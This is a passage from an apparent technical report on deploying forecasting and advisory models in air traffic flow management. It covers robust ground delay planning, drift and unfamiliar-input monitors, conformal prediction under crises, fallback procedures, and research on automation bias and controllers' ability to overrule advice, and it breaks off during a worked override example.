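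Suppose an airport can land 40 flights an hour, or 20 if a storm arrives, which has probability *q*. An unused slot costs 1. Each flight above capacity costs 3, because holding an aircraft in the air costs more than holding it at the gate. For a plan of *x* flights, between 20 and 40, the expected cost is

$$C(x,q) = (1-q)(40-x) + 3q(x-20)$$

If the forecast gives *q* = 0.1, the plan with the lowest expected cost is 40 flights, at 3 × 0.1 × 20 = 6. If *q* may lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4, that plan's expected cost could be as high as 24, and the robust plan is 25 flights.

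| Planned flights | Cost if *q* = 0 | Cost if *q* = 0.1 | Cost if *q* = 0.4 | Worst in this range | Cost if the airport closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 24 | 120 |
| 25 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| 20 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 20 | 60 |

The plan of 25 flights has a penalty of 15 throughout this range, because either 15 slots go unused or five flights exceed capacity at 3 each. If the forecast was right, that is 9 more than the expected penalty for the plan of 40. The robust plan has the lower expected penalty only if the true probability of the storm is above 0.25.

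The plan therefore depends largely on the choice of range. The robust plan is 25 flights if the upper limit is above 0.25 and 40 if it is below. Someone has to judge how wrong the forecast could be, because the formula doesn't determine that.

This set doesn't include a total closure, because every distribution in it splits the probability between capacities of 40 and 20. If ash closed the airport, the plan of 25 flights would cost 75, five times its supposed worst cost. That is less than the 120 for the plan of 40, but the right plan would be to send no flights.

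Adding a capacity of zero to the list gives only limited protection. Moving from *q* = 0.1 to *q* = 0.4 shifts a probability of 0.3 by 20 flights, which is a distance of 6. With a radius of 6, the set could give a closure a probability of at most 0.2. The planner would therefore treat a closure as only a possibility, but on the day of the ash cloud it is certain.

### What the ground delay studies found

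In *Distributionally Robust Ground Delay Programs with Learning-Driven Airport Capacity Predictions*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 30 large US airports. They trained neural networks to forecast each airport's capacity from the weather and planned delays for 10,869 flights on 31 December 2019. They then simulated capacities 10% to 100% below the forecast. The robust plans cost only 0.002% to 0.116% less than the stochastic ones. Some of that difference may be noise, since the two methods can return slightly different plans even at a radius of zero, where they solve the same problem.

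A later version, described in *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), produced much larger savings. The study used the same 30 airports and deliberately chose six days of 2019 when the forecasts had overestimated capacity.

| Simulated cut in capacity | Saving compared with stochastic planning, across the six days |
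|---|---|
| 10% | −0.1% to 0.8% |
| 20% | 3.4% to 5.7% |
| 30% | 7.3% to 10.9% |
| 40% | 9.0% to 14.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% to 15.6% |

These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers tried a range of radii and reported the best one for each day and each cut, which no planner could have known beforehand. The best radius was 0.03 or less for a 10% cut and 0.07 to 0.10 for a 50% cut, so choosing a good radius requires knowing roughly how wrong the forecast is.

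The penalty for departure queues may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The 2025 version applied the airborne penalty, three times the penalty for waiting at the gate, to aircraft queuing to depart. The 2024 formula appears to have applied the ordinary ground penalty. A higher penalty for queues favours cautious plans, and in 2025 the robust plans reduced departure queues most.

Both studies also created their low capacities by shifting probability among values already possible under the forecast, with a limit on how much each probability could change. Even the "100%" cut may therefore have fallen short of a full closure. Both treated capacities at different airports as independent, although a large storm or a network failure would reduce many of them together.

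A more convincing study used real capacities from Denver airport. Wu, Estes and Li (2023), in the current version of *Distributionally Robust Airport Ground Holding Problem under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, fitted their forecasts and chose the radius using only data from 2021 and 2022, then tested the plans on 84 later days of severe weather. The robust plans cost 2.6% less than stochastic plans on average and 7.8% less on the worst tenth of days.

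They also tested plain robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities and plans for one low capacity. It reduced the cost of the worst days by 6.3% but raised the average cost by 0.3%. In simulations where capacity averaged 20% below the forecast, it saved slightly more on average than the distributionally robust method (10.7% against 9.6%). When capacity was less than about 2.5% below the forecast, stochastic planning had the lowest cost. The distributionally robust method therefore seems most useful when forecast errors are moderate.

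The Denver radius gives little protection against a closure. It equals 5% of the airport's median capacity, summed over the planning period. If the starting point is a day of typical capacity, the set allows at most about a 5% probability of a complete closure.

Computing time is another constraint. For a day with 679 flights, the faster exact method took 66 to 89 minutes on a 36-processor server with 1,000 capacity scenarios, and four to six minutes with 100. A quicker approximation produced plans of similar quality at Denver, but it uses only capacities that appear in the forecast's samples, so it rules out a closure if none of the samples is zero.

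All three studies measure the cost of delay, so they are evidence about service. Fewer aircraft circling near an airport may also ease controllers' workload, but none of the studies measured that.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Cautious planning handles forecasts that are somewhat wrong, but staff need a warning when the errors are larger. The simplest monitor checks whether each input is within its usual range, so it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

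Take the number of departures planned in the past hour and the number that actually left. Both vary a lot, but they normally rise and fall together. If planned departures are well above average and actual departures well below, something has gone wrong, even though an airport often sees each figure separately. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of such relationships:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

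Here μ is the average of the training inputs, and Σ records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. Suppose the two counts have a correlation of 0.9. An hour in which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of about 1.5. If one count is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the other is 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, and the monitor raises an alarm.

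This measure works poorly when normal traffic has several distinct patterns, such as day and night. An hour with traffic halfway between those patterns may be close to the average but unlike any hour on record. The software can instead measure the distance to the most similar past hours, which requires more computing but fewer assumptions.

Some teams train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This works only if the models make different errors. Predictions from tree-based models all level off when traffic exceeds the busiest hours in their training data, so five such models could all predict a 15-minute delay when the true delay will be an hour.

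An unfamiliar input does not necessarily mean a bad forecast. The monitor may flag light traffic on a public holiday, for example, even though it causes no trouble. Missing a bad forecast is worse, and this can happen after a hidden loss of capacity, such as an unrecorded radar failure, because the inputs still look normal.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm watches the model's errors instead of its inputs, so it can catch a hidden loss of capacity once forecasts start to go wrong. One common design adds up the excess error over time:

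$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

Here *e*ₜ is the size of the latest error and *k* is an allowance for ordinary error. Suppose a forecast of hourly sector entries is usually off by three flights, the allowance is five and the alarm sounds when *S* passes 12. In ordinary hours *S* stays at or near zero. If a disruption raises the error to 11, *S* goes to 6, 12 and 18, and the alarm sounds in the third hour. If the model gradually gets worse until its typical error is six, the alarm takes 13 hours to sound. Lowering the alarm limit from 12 to five would catch the disruption in its first hour but produce more false alarms.

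When a model forecasts hours ahead, managers can learn early from a drift alarm that old forecasts have failed, but they learn much later whether new ones are safe to use. If a network fails at 15:30, the forecasts for 15:30 that the model made at 11:30 go wrong immediately, which shows that conditions have changed. But managers must wait until 19:30 to find out whether the four-hour forecast made at 15:30 was accurate.

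Managers' own actions can also trigger the forecast-error alarm. If the model correctly forecasts 55 flights and managers hold 15 of them, 40 enter the sector and the software records an error of 15. The software should store the restrictions in force with each forecast and either exclude the restricted hours from the error calculation or compare the forecast with planned demand.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

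Many forecasts come with a range, such as 30 to 38 landings, that should contain the outcome a stated share of the time. These ranges are often too narrow. In a 2025 study, Wu and colleagues tested ranges that should have contained the actual airport capacity 90% of the time. At most airports, they did so between 45% and 75% of the time, and for departures from Salt Lake City, 38% of the time. Only arrivals at Memphis exceeded 90%. The actual capacities were themselves estimates, which may account for some of the misses, but the test weeks came from throughout 2019, not from a special set of crises.

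The width of a predicted range matters, as well as how often it contains the outcome. In the 2024 study, the range for arrivals at Atlanta always contained the outcome on the test day, but it was about 26 aircraft wide for each quarter of an hour. In the 2025 study, the range was 11 aircraft wide and contained the outcome 60% of the time.

Conformal prediction sets the width of a forecast interval from the model's past errors. The team runs the model on *n* past cases it was not trained on and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. For an interval that should miss the true value with probability α, the team takes the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and adds it to and subtracts it from each new forecast. With 99 past hours and a 90% coverage target (α = 0.1), this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 minutes, a forecast delay of 20 minutes becomes an interval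 from 8 to 32 minutes.

If the new hour comes from the same conditions as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it will be among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, although a poor model produces wide intervals. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability.

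A crisis breaks the exchangeability assumption. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that such violations are common and can make standard conformal prediction give misleading intervals. According to *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on measuring uncertainty, even ordinary splits of data by time violate exchangeability, and some conformal methods fail badly even when the violation is slight.

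In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on test images like those used for calibration but failed on images from a different setting. It also failed when the researchers changed only how common each class was. A similar change at an airport would be a week in which long delays are suddenly frequent.

The guarantee covers only the average over all cases, so it can hold even if the intervals are wrong in every crisis. Suppose 1% of hours are crises. Intervals that are right in 91% of ordinary hours and in no crisis hours are still right 0.99 × 91% ≈ 90% of the time. In a week when half the hours are crises, they would be right less than half the time. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage falls below target when cases from a harder group become more common.

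One remedy is to recalibrate on new data, but there may be too little of it. A 90% interval needs at least nine past errors and a 99% interval needs 99. The US ground stop of November 2026 lasted less than five hours, so hourly errors from the stop itself would have been too few for even a 90% interval.

Another approach is to give more weight to past cases that resemble the current one. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that some of these methods need weights tied to the distribution of the data. Nobody knows that distribution in the first hours of an unprecedented event. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) presents a correction that works without known outcomes from the new conditions. On standard image collections, it reduced the loss of coverage but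 made the sets of possible answers larger.

Software can also adjust the interval as results arrive. To capture 90% of results, it might widen the interval by 4.5 minutes on each side after a miss and narrow it by 0.5 after a hit, so that one miss in ten keeps the width steady. If the interval is 12 minutes either side and a crisis raises the errors to 60 minutes, it takes 11 misses in a row before the interval is wide enough. With hourly results, the crisis may be over by then, and the long-run average can still be close to 90%.

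Conformal intervals are more useful as a warning than as a guarantee of coverage during a crisis. If several 90% intervals in a row miss the actual delay, conditions have probably changed. An interval that widens to span everything from no delay to three hours gives managers little to plan with, which is a good reason to stop using the forecast.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 0.1% of hours are crises, and a monitor catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary hours. In 100,000 hours there are 100 crisis hours, of which it catches 95. There are also 99,900 ordinary hours, which produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

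$$P(\text{crisis} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%. One such monitor gives roughly 88 false alarms a year, fewer than two a week, which a busy centre could live with. Twenty sectors with a monitor each would give almost five a day, and staff would soon start to ignore them.

| Monitor | Crisis hours caught | False alarms per ordinary hour | Alarms that are real |
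|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| The same monitor with a stricter limit | 80% | 0.1% | 44% |
| Two monitors that must agree, with independent errors | 90% | 0.01% | 90% |
| Two monitors that must agree, but half of one's false alarms also set off the other | 90% | 0.5% | 15% |

The figures for the stricter limit are invented, but the trade-off is typical. Requiring two monitors to agree appears to be the best option only when their errors don't coincide. Monitors that read the same feed will often make errors at the same time, just as sensor cross-checks fail when the sensors share a network.

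Whether 9% is too low depends on how much benefit is lost when an alarm interrupts the model. For each crisis hour the monitor catches, it interrupts the model in 10.5 ordinary hours. Switching the model off at every alarm is worthwhile if the harm avoided in one crisis hour is more than 10.5 times the benefit lost in one ordinary hour. That may well be true of an advisory model that could overload a sector and normally saves a few minutes of delay, but it is less likely for a forecast used only for staff rosters.

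The team can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. A single alarm might display a warning and stop suggestions from taking effect by default, while a second type of alarm, or a failed condition from the scope statement, would withdraw the advice. This reduces interruptions, but if the first alarm was real, the wrong advice can do harm for longer.

The detection rate is uncertain, and a monitor that caught all ten crises on record could still miss about one in four future crises. Testers should count events as well as hours, since an alarm in the first hour of a five-hour crisis is far more useful than alarms in all four later hours.

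### Switching to the fallback

In a sudden failure, staff have to act before they know the cause. Soon after the November 2026 ground stop, CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cited sources who said that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. EconoTimes reported that three days after the failure, officials were still considering user error, an installation problem or a faulty router. A manager who needed a diagnosis before switching off a model would still have been waiting. The signs that trigger the fallback should therefore be ones that staff can see on their screens or hear on the phone.

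The table gives a possible procedure for the imaginary reroute adviser whose scope statement appeared earlier.

| Sign | Who switches | What staff do instead |
|---|---|---|
| A data feed is late or a listed condition fails | The software | Use raw flight counts and the capacities that supervisors have confirmed |
| An unfamiliar-input or drift alarm | The flow manager, or the software if nobody responds within ten minutes | The same, with standard reroutes that the centre prepared in advance |
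| A controller reports an overload after an accepted reroute | Any supervisor | Cap traffic into the sector, then recount the flights in its neighbours |
| A centre loses its voice or data links | The senior manager on duty, with the national command centre if they can reach it | Stop departures, then release them at a fixed low rate that each centre has agreed |

The software may switch the adviser off by itself, but only a person should switch it back on. Otherwise a feed that keeps failing and recovering could turn the advice on and off several times an hour.

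The last resort is a ground stop, like the one the FAA issued in November 2026, which requires no forecast but severely disrupts service. If the fallback has several levels, staff can use a milder measure for a smaller failure.

Switching off the adviser in the middle of a plan can overload a sector. Suppose sector B expects 30 flights and can take 40. The adviser proposes moving 20 flights into B and 10 of B's own flights into sector C, leaving B exactly full. If managers have carried out only the first part when the adviser stops, B will receive 50 flights. The fallback should therefore begin by listing the reroutes already in force and recounting the flights in every affected sector.

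The fallback also has limited capacity. If managers can arrange 60 reroutes an hour with the adviser and 20 without it, a closure that requires 40 an hour will soon overwhelm them when they work without it. They should reduce traffic before they start working by hand. In Britain in August 2023, stored flight plans gave staff about four hours to do this, but most failures will allow much less time. Holding departures does nothing about aircraft already in the air, so the delay before the switch reduces safety.

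A fallback should share as little as possible with the model it replaces, or both may stop together, as the British flight-plan software and its backup did. A screen of raw flight counts may also stop with the advisory model if it depends on the same server.

### How often to rehearse

Real events give managers too little practice. Nationwide ground stops are so rare that most managers on duty during the next one may never have handled one before. Manual skills also fade when software does the routine work.

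Rehearsals find broken equipment as well as rusty staff. Suppose some part of the fallback, such as a phone list or a backup display, breaks without anyone noticing once every two years on average. If the centre tests it once a year and repairs any fault straight away, it will be broken about 21% of the time. With a monthly test, the figure drops to 2%. For faults that occur at random with rate λ and tests at intervals of *T*, the share of time is

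$$U = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

which is close to λ*T*/2 when tests are frequent.

A reasonable schedule might therefore include a short equipment test every month and a full session for each flow manager twice a year. A centre with 24 flow managers would need 48 individual sessions a year, or about one a week. This is a serious commitment of staff time, though group sessions would reduce it. Some equipment tests should use live but quiet traffic, with a second manager ready to step in, because a training room may have working connections that the control room lacks.

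The centre should record how long the switch took, how many sectors went over capacity and how much delay the fallback caused. It should not excuse an overload because the switch was quick and the delay small, since overloads are a safety problem and delay is a service problem.

### Returning to service and retraining

After a brief dropout in one feed, meeting the switch-on conditions in the scope statement may be enough to turn the model back on. After a real crisis, the team also needs evidence that the model's new forecasts are good. It can run the model with its advice hidden and compare the results with simple flight counts. This check takes at least as long as the forecast looks ahead. For example, the November 2026 stop ended at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, so nobody could have checked a four-hour forecast made with fresh data until 12:15 a.m.

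Two or three hours of good results are weak evidence that the model is reliable again, so it should first resume advising on the sectors where traffic is closest to normal. The threshold for resuming should also be stricter than the threshold for stopping. If the model stops advising when a sector's capacity falls below 70% of its usual value, it might wait for 80% before it resumes, so that it doesn't switch on and off repeatedly when capacity hovers around 70%. A model that uses last week's traffic as an input needs another check exactly one week after the crisis, when the disrupted traffic becomes part of that input.

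Retraining is a separate decision and usually less urgent. The team should first find out why the model failed. If a feed delivered old positions, retraining the model on them would teach it the feed's error. If the model had no input to represent a closure, more data would not add one. Retraining is useful when the records are sound and the new conditions are likely to last or return.

Before a retrained version replaces the old one, the team should show that it performs better on the kind of event that caused the failure, tested on a crisis that was not used in its training. The team should also show that the new version performs no worse on ordinary days and earlier crises, with service and safety results reported separately. The old version should stay available in case the new one fails unexpectedly.

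The monitors need the same attention, because their limits were set for the old model. The team has to recalculate the conformal intervals from the new model's errors, since intervals that were right 90% of the time for the old model aren't guaranteed to be right that often for the new one. It also has to reset the drift alarm's allowance and, if it uses robust planning, should test the radius again.

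Retraining can also cause the unfamiliar-input monitor to miss events it should flag. If the team adds three days of a network failure to the monitor's record of past traffic, the next such failure will closely match that record and may raise no alarm, even though the model has learned from only one example and may still forecast badly. The team should keep those three days out of the record until the model has passed tests on similar events.

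## Keeping people able to judge and overrule the advice

A common argument for using an imperfect model, that a person makes the final decision, holds only to the extent that the person rejects the model's wrong suggestions. Flow managers can reject any suggestion from the imaginary reroute adviser described earlier, but if they accept half of the wrong ones, their final say only halves the harm.

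### What the person needs

A crisis reduces everything a manager needs to overrule bad advice: time to examine it, information that doesn't come from the model, the skill to judge the advice, the authority to refuse it, and a workable alternative.

Time is the easiest constraint to calculate. Suppose it takes three minutes to check a suggestion properly, so one manager can check 20 an hour. If the adviser makes ten suggestions in an ordinary hour, the manager has time to spare. If a closure raises that to 40, the manager has to accept or reject at least 20 of them without a proper check, even without interruptions.

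Managers have fewer independent ways to check the advice than it seems. If a manager compares the advice with a sector count from the same feed, an error in that feed will appear in both. During the US network failure of November 2026, a manager who doubted the screen may also have had trouble phoning a colleague to check.

Managers who rely on the tool may already be out of practice, and a rare disruption requires judgements that even a practised manager has seldom made. Formal authority may be clear, but in a crisis more decisions move to the national or European centre, and a local manager who rejects part of a shared plan may delay everyone else. Regulators can require human oversight, but this doesn't give managers more time or better information.

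A person who rejects a reroute still needs an alternative, because the overload that prompted it remains. Another sector usually has room on a quiet day, but during a large closure the neighbouring sectors may all be full, which leaves only ground delay.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the software failed to flag. Complacency is a closely related habit of checking the software too rarely. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and explained them as effects of attention. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

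That describes a flow manager's job fairly well. It also suggests that complacency can be more than carelessness. Someone who spends little time checking software that is right 99 times in 100 is using limited attention sensibly on most days. The habit becomes a problem when the software's error rate jumps and the person still checks as little as before.

An experiment in medicine shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Reading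 mammograms is very different from managing air traffic, but managers would also get a run of good advice followed by bad from a model that works well until its first crisis.

### Experiments with working controllers

Carvell and colleagues note that no system in use automates controllers' decisions, so the evidence comes from simulators. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than without it.

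Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. An aid that missed conflicts seemed to do more harm than one that raised false alarms, though the difference was marginal.

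Newer European projects have mostly asked a different question, whether controllers accept advice. MAHALO is the largest of them. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, analyses data from 32 of the 34 controllers recruited in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received a suggested change of heading in each of 18 short runs. Some suggestions imitated the controller's own earlier solutions, some imitated the group's, and some came from a model that optimised the flight paths and ignored people's preferences. The display showed the new heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe directions, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

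Personalised advice had mixed results. Controllers agreed with personal and group advice more than with optimised advice in one Swedish scenario, but preferred the optimised advice in one Italian scenario. The distance the advice left between aircraft probably explains part of this. The optimised advice aimed for about 7 nautical miles in Italy and over 10 in Sweden, and controllers generally responded better when the distance was close to the one they preferred. The personal advice also only roughly imitated each controller, because each had supplied too little data to train a model and many solved the same conflict differently each time.

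The level of explanation had no significant overall effect, though the data suggested that controllers agreed with the advice less as explanations became more detailed. Westin and colleagues argue that this needn't be a failure, since a controller who knows exactly what the advice aims for can more easily see that they would do something else. The experiment did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether explanations help people catch it. Personalised advice that copies a controller's habits is also a poor second opinion, and acceptance ratings won't reveal this because such advice is easy to accept.

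Trials with flow managers are much rarer. Valle, Lema and colleagues describe one from the TAPAS project in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. Spanish operational staff spent three days with a learned tool that resolved overloads around Madrid on some of the busiest days of 2019. The paper does not give the number of participants.

The tool worked on all the overloaded sectors together, so managers had to accept or reject its plan as a whole, even if they objected to only one part. They also found that the tool explained too much. They wanted to see how the plan would affect each sector, and didn't need to know during operations how the algorithm had reached it. They said they would come to trust the tool by using it, as they already trust the European system that assigns departure slots, even though they can't see how that system works. But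 trust built through daily use is based almost entirely on ordinary days, which provide little evidence of whether the tool is reliable during an ash closure.

TAPAS also tested a tool for resolving conflicts between aircraft. In some runs the tool acted automatically and then malfunctioned, and the controllers noticed and took over every time. Valle and colleagues expected this because the participants were well trained. The controllers worried that years of monitoring would erode the skill they had used to take over, but a three-day trial is too short to test this.

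For the newest study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon, the two agents from Project Bluebird. The display highlighted the aircraft that each agent had identified as relevant to its next decision, which let the controllers diagnose mistakes. Hawk, for example, treated one aircraft as a risk because another was gaining on it at 12 knots, a difference the controllers dismissed as "basically nothing". At that rate, it takes 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles.

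Falcon also showed its plans for all the aircraft involved. Controllers valued this but found it a lot to interpret. Seeing how an agent worked did not make them trust it if they thought it controlled traffic badly, and repeated mistakes made them steadily more negative. These are preliminary findings from an unstated number of controllers. They fit an earlier field study of British controllers and instructors, *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025), which describes trust as something staff build and maintain through everyday work.

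### Experiments with students

Students are easier to recruit, so experiments with them can be larger. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 undergraduates in a simplified air traffic simulation. Software resolved conflicts by itself for half of them. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided what to do. In both groups, the software handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed six.

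The students whose software acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of those conflicts they caught. Two jets approaching head-on at cruising speed would get 3.2 nautical miles closer in 12.1 seconds, but a flow manager planning two hours ahead would hardly notice the delay.

Licensed staff may not behave like students. Hurter, Degas and colleagues compared the two in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, part of ARTIMATION, another European project. They tested 11 experts, all instructors or former controllers, and 10 students, although the abstract reverses those numbers. Participants watched a traffic situation for 45 seconds, studied a computer's solution for up to a minute and then drew their own. The display showed the solution alone, added a heat map of safe and unsafe paths,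 or presented the conflict as a step-by-step story.

All 11 experts preferred the plain solution, mainly because they could decide faster. Students trusted the advice more than the experts did and rated all three displays as more acceptable. In the interviews, experts tended to compare the computer's solution with their own and assume that theirs was better. Students treated the two as equals, and more often said that a different proposal made them doubt their own plan. An experiment with students may therefore overstate how readily experienced staff accept advice and understate how often they reject good advice.

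### Design choices and the evidence for them

There is a good argument for showing uncertainty, but little direct evidence from controllers. A forecast of 38 flights for a sector that can take 40 looks safe, while a range of 34 to 46 gives the manager a reason to look again. The range is useful only if it reflects the real uncertainty, and the airport capacity forecasts discussed earlier had ranges that were often much too narrow. In a crisis, a label such as "92% confident" may be worse than no label. The age of each input is a more basic measure but easier to trust, because it stays correct in conditions the model can't handle, provided the clocks work.

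The experiments support short explanations that a manager can check. These could show the number of flights in each affected sector before and after the reroute, or the few flights that drove the decision. Longer explanations suit training and investigations. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, note that showing more of how automation works usually helps people use it accurately but can also make them more inclined to agree with it. A team should therefore test an explanation on wrong advice as well as right advice, because one that raises acceptance of both equally isn't helping managers tell them apart.

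A screen can also prompt managers to enter their own plan before it shows the model's. This makes them look at the traffic first and gives them something to compare the advice with. It could plausibly remedy the self-doubt that students reported in ARTIMATION, but nobody seems to have tested it directly with controllers. A centre could test this using the design of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, in which 150 members of the public judged the guilt of defendants either before or after they saw a wrong assessment from an AI system. Managers wouldn't have time to write out a full plan for every suggestion in a crisis, but picking the sector that should take the extra flights takes a few seconds.

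Records of which suggestions were accepted or overridden are simple to keep but easy to misread. The invented figures below are for two managers who each received 200 suggestions, ten of which were wrong.

| | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Good suggestions rejected | 18 of 190 | 11 of 190 |

Both managers rejected 10% of the advice, but the first accepted eight wrong suggestions and the second accepted one, so the override rate alone cannot distinguish them. In live operations nobody knows for certain which suggestions were wrong, so experienced colleagues have to review a sample, including some that managers accepted, using only the information available at the time. The record should also include how long each decision took, because a manager who accepts a 12-flight reroute in two seconds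 has not checked it.

The way managers have to record their decisions also affects what they decide. If accepting advice takes one click and rejecting it takes a form with six boxes, busy managers will accept more. They will also accept more if supervisors ask them to justify every override that adds delay but never ask about acceptances. Rejecting should take about as much effort as accepting, and managers should be able to choose a reason from a short list afterwards.

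Training people on model failures is sensible, but one demonstration is probably not enough. General Aviation News (2009) quotes a researcher who expected people to become more cautious after one automation failure. In her simulation, the groups with more automation were still slower to detect the next failure. This press report is weak evidence, but it supports training on several different failures over a longer period.

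*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that trainers could copy. Twenty professional controllers handled dense traffic for eight minutes with extra automation, eight minutes with normal tools, and eight minutes with the automation back but faulty. In the last phase, the software marked some conflicts as being dealt with when it was doing nothing about them. A version of the exercise for flow management could mark a reroute as agreed when nobody at the receiving centre had seen it.

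Regular work without the tool addresses both complacency and loss of skill. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that periodically returning control to the operator prevents complacency. Software can also decide when to do this. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system, tested on 14 professionals, that measures vigilance from brain activity and eye movements and adjusts the automation to match. A simpler option is a roster in which each manager works one shift a month without advice. If the centre picks those shifts at random, it can also fairly compare delay with and without the tool, though those shifts will probably have some extra delay.

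### The case for keeping the tool on

A serious counterargument is that people also perform badly when they have too much to do, and a tool that takes over routine work may leave them more attention for whatever is unusual. The experiments with controllers support part of this, since reliable aids reduced workload and improved detection. Students in the Griffiths experiment also did worse when they felt busier. When they rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of catching a conflict the software had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. Greater fatigue also made them miss more.

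More trust does not always mean less checking, either. In the same experiment, students caught more of the missed conflicts when their trust was higher than usual, whereas an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues linked rising trust to slower responses. Much of the evidence against imperfect automation comes from systems that only raise alerts. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* points out that this evidence may not apply to systems that also propose solutions.

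The two views make different predictions about something a team can measure. Let *m*₀ be the share of sector overloads that managers fail to prevent without the tool. Let *m*ᵣ be that share when they have the tool and its advice is right, and *m*_w the share when its advice is wrong. If a fraction *e* of the advice is wrong, the tool prevents more overloads than it causes when

$$(1-e)\,m_r + e\,m_w < m_0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e < \frac{m_0 - m_r}{m_w - m_r}$$

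| Invented figures | Without the tool | Advice right | Advice wrong | Highest tolerable share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5% | 2% | 32% | 10% |
| Crisis | 25% | 10% | 60% | 30% |

With these figures, the tool can be wrong three times as often in a crisis and still be worth using, because unaided managers struggle then too. If a fifth of its advice is wrong in the crisis, managers fail to prevent 20% of overloads with the tool and 25% without it. If two fifths is wrong, they fail to prevent 30% with it, so the centre should switch it off. Neither view can be right for every tool, and the answer for each depends on three failure rates that hardly anyone has measured with flow managers.

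To measure whether the tool frees managers' attention and whether they still catch its mistakes, a team would put working managers through the same simulated crises with and without it, at moderate and very high workload, and make some of the advice wrong without telling them. Each run should also include a problem missing from the tool's data, such as a phone call warning that an airport has run out of parking space. If the tool frees attention, managers who have it should act on that call sooner. If they respond no faster and also miss the wrong advice, the tool has not helped them.

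A test needs about 80 trials of each kind to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 40%. Twenty-four managers doing four trials of each kind would provide 96, although repeated trials by the same person give somewhat less information than trials by different people. The test needs to scatter the wrong suggestions among many good ones, or managers will start to expect them.

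The team should report overloads and delay separately, and count events instead of relying on ratings. Borghini and colleagues scored performance by dividing an expert's rating by the controller's self-rating, then dividing by the time taken to answer a pop-up question. If an expert gives two controllers a 4 and they answer equally fast, one who rates themselves 2 scores twice as high as one who rates themselves 4, so the score is a poor measure of whether either controller caught the fault.

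### One override, minute by minute

Suppose thunderstorms have cut sector A's capacity from 40 flights an hour to 30, and 42 flights are scheduled to enter it between 15:30 and 16:30. The reroute adviser recommends moving 12 of them, all still on the ground, into sector B at a neighbouring centre. It predicts 26 flights in B, which has a capacity of 40. The suggestion expires at 14:12, but the first of the 12 flights leaves at 14:30 and its airline needs 20 minutes to change the flight plan and fuel load, so the real deadline is 14:10.

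| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | The screen warns that A will be over capacity. The manager picks B and C as the sectors to use, and the suggestion then appears |
| 14:03 | The manager sees that B's capacity figure dates from 13:15 and that the storm has since moved towards B |
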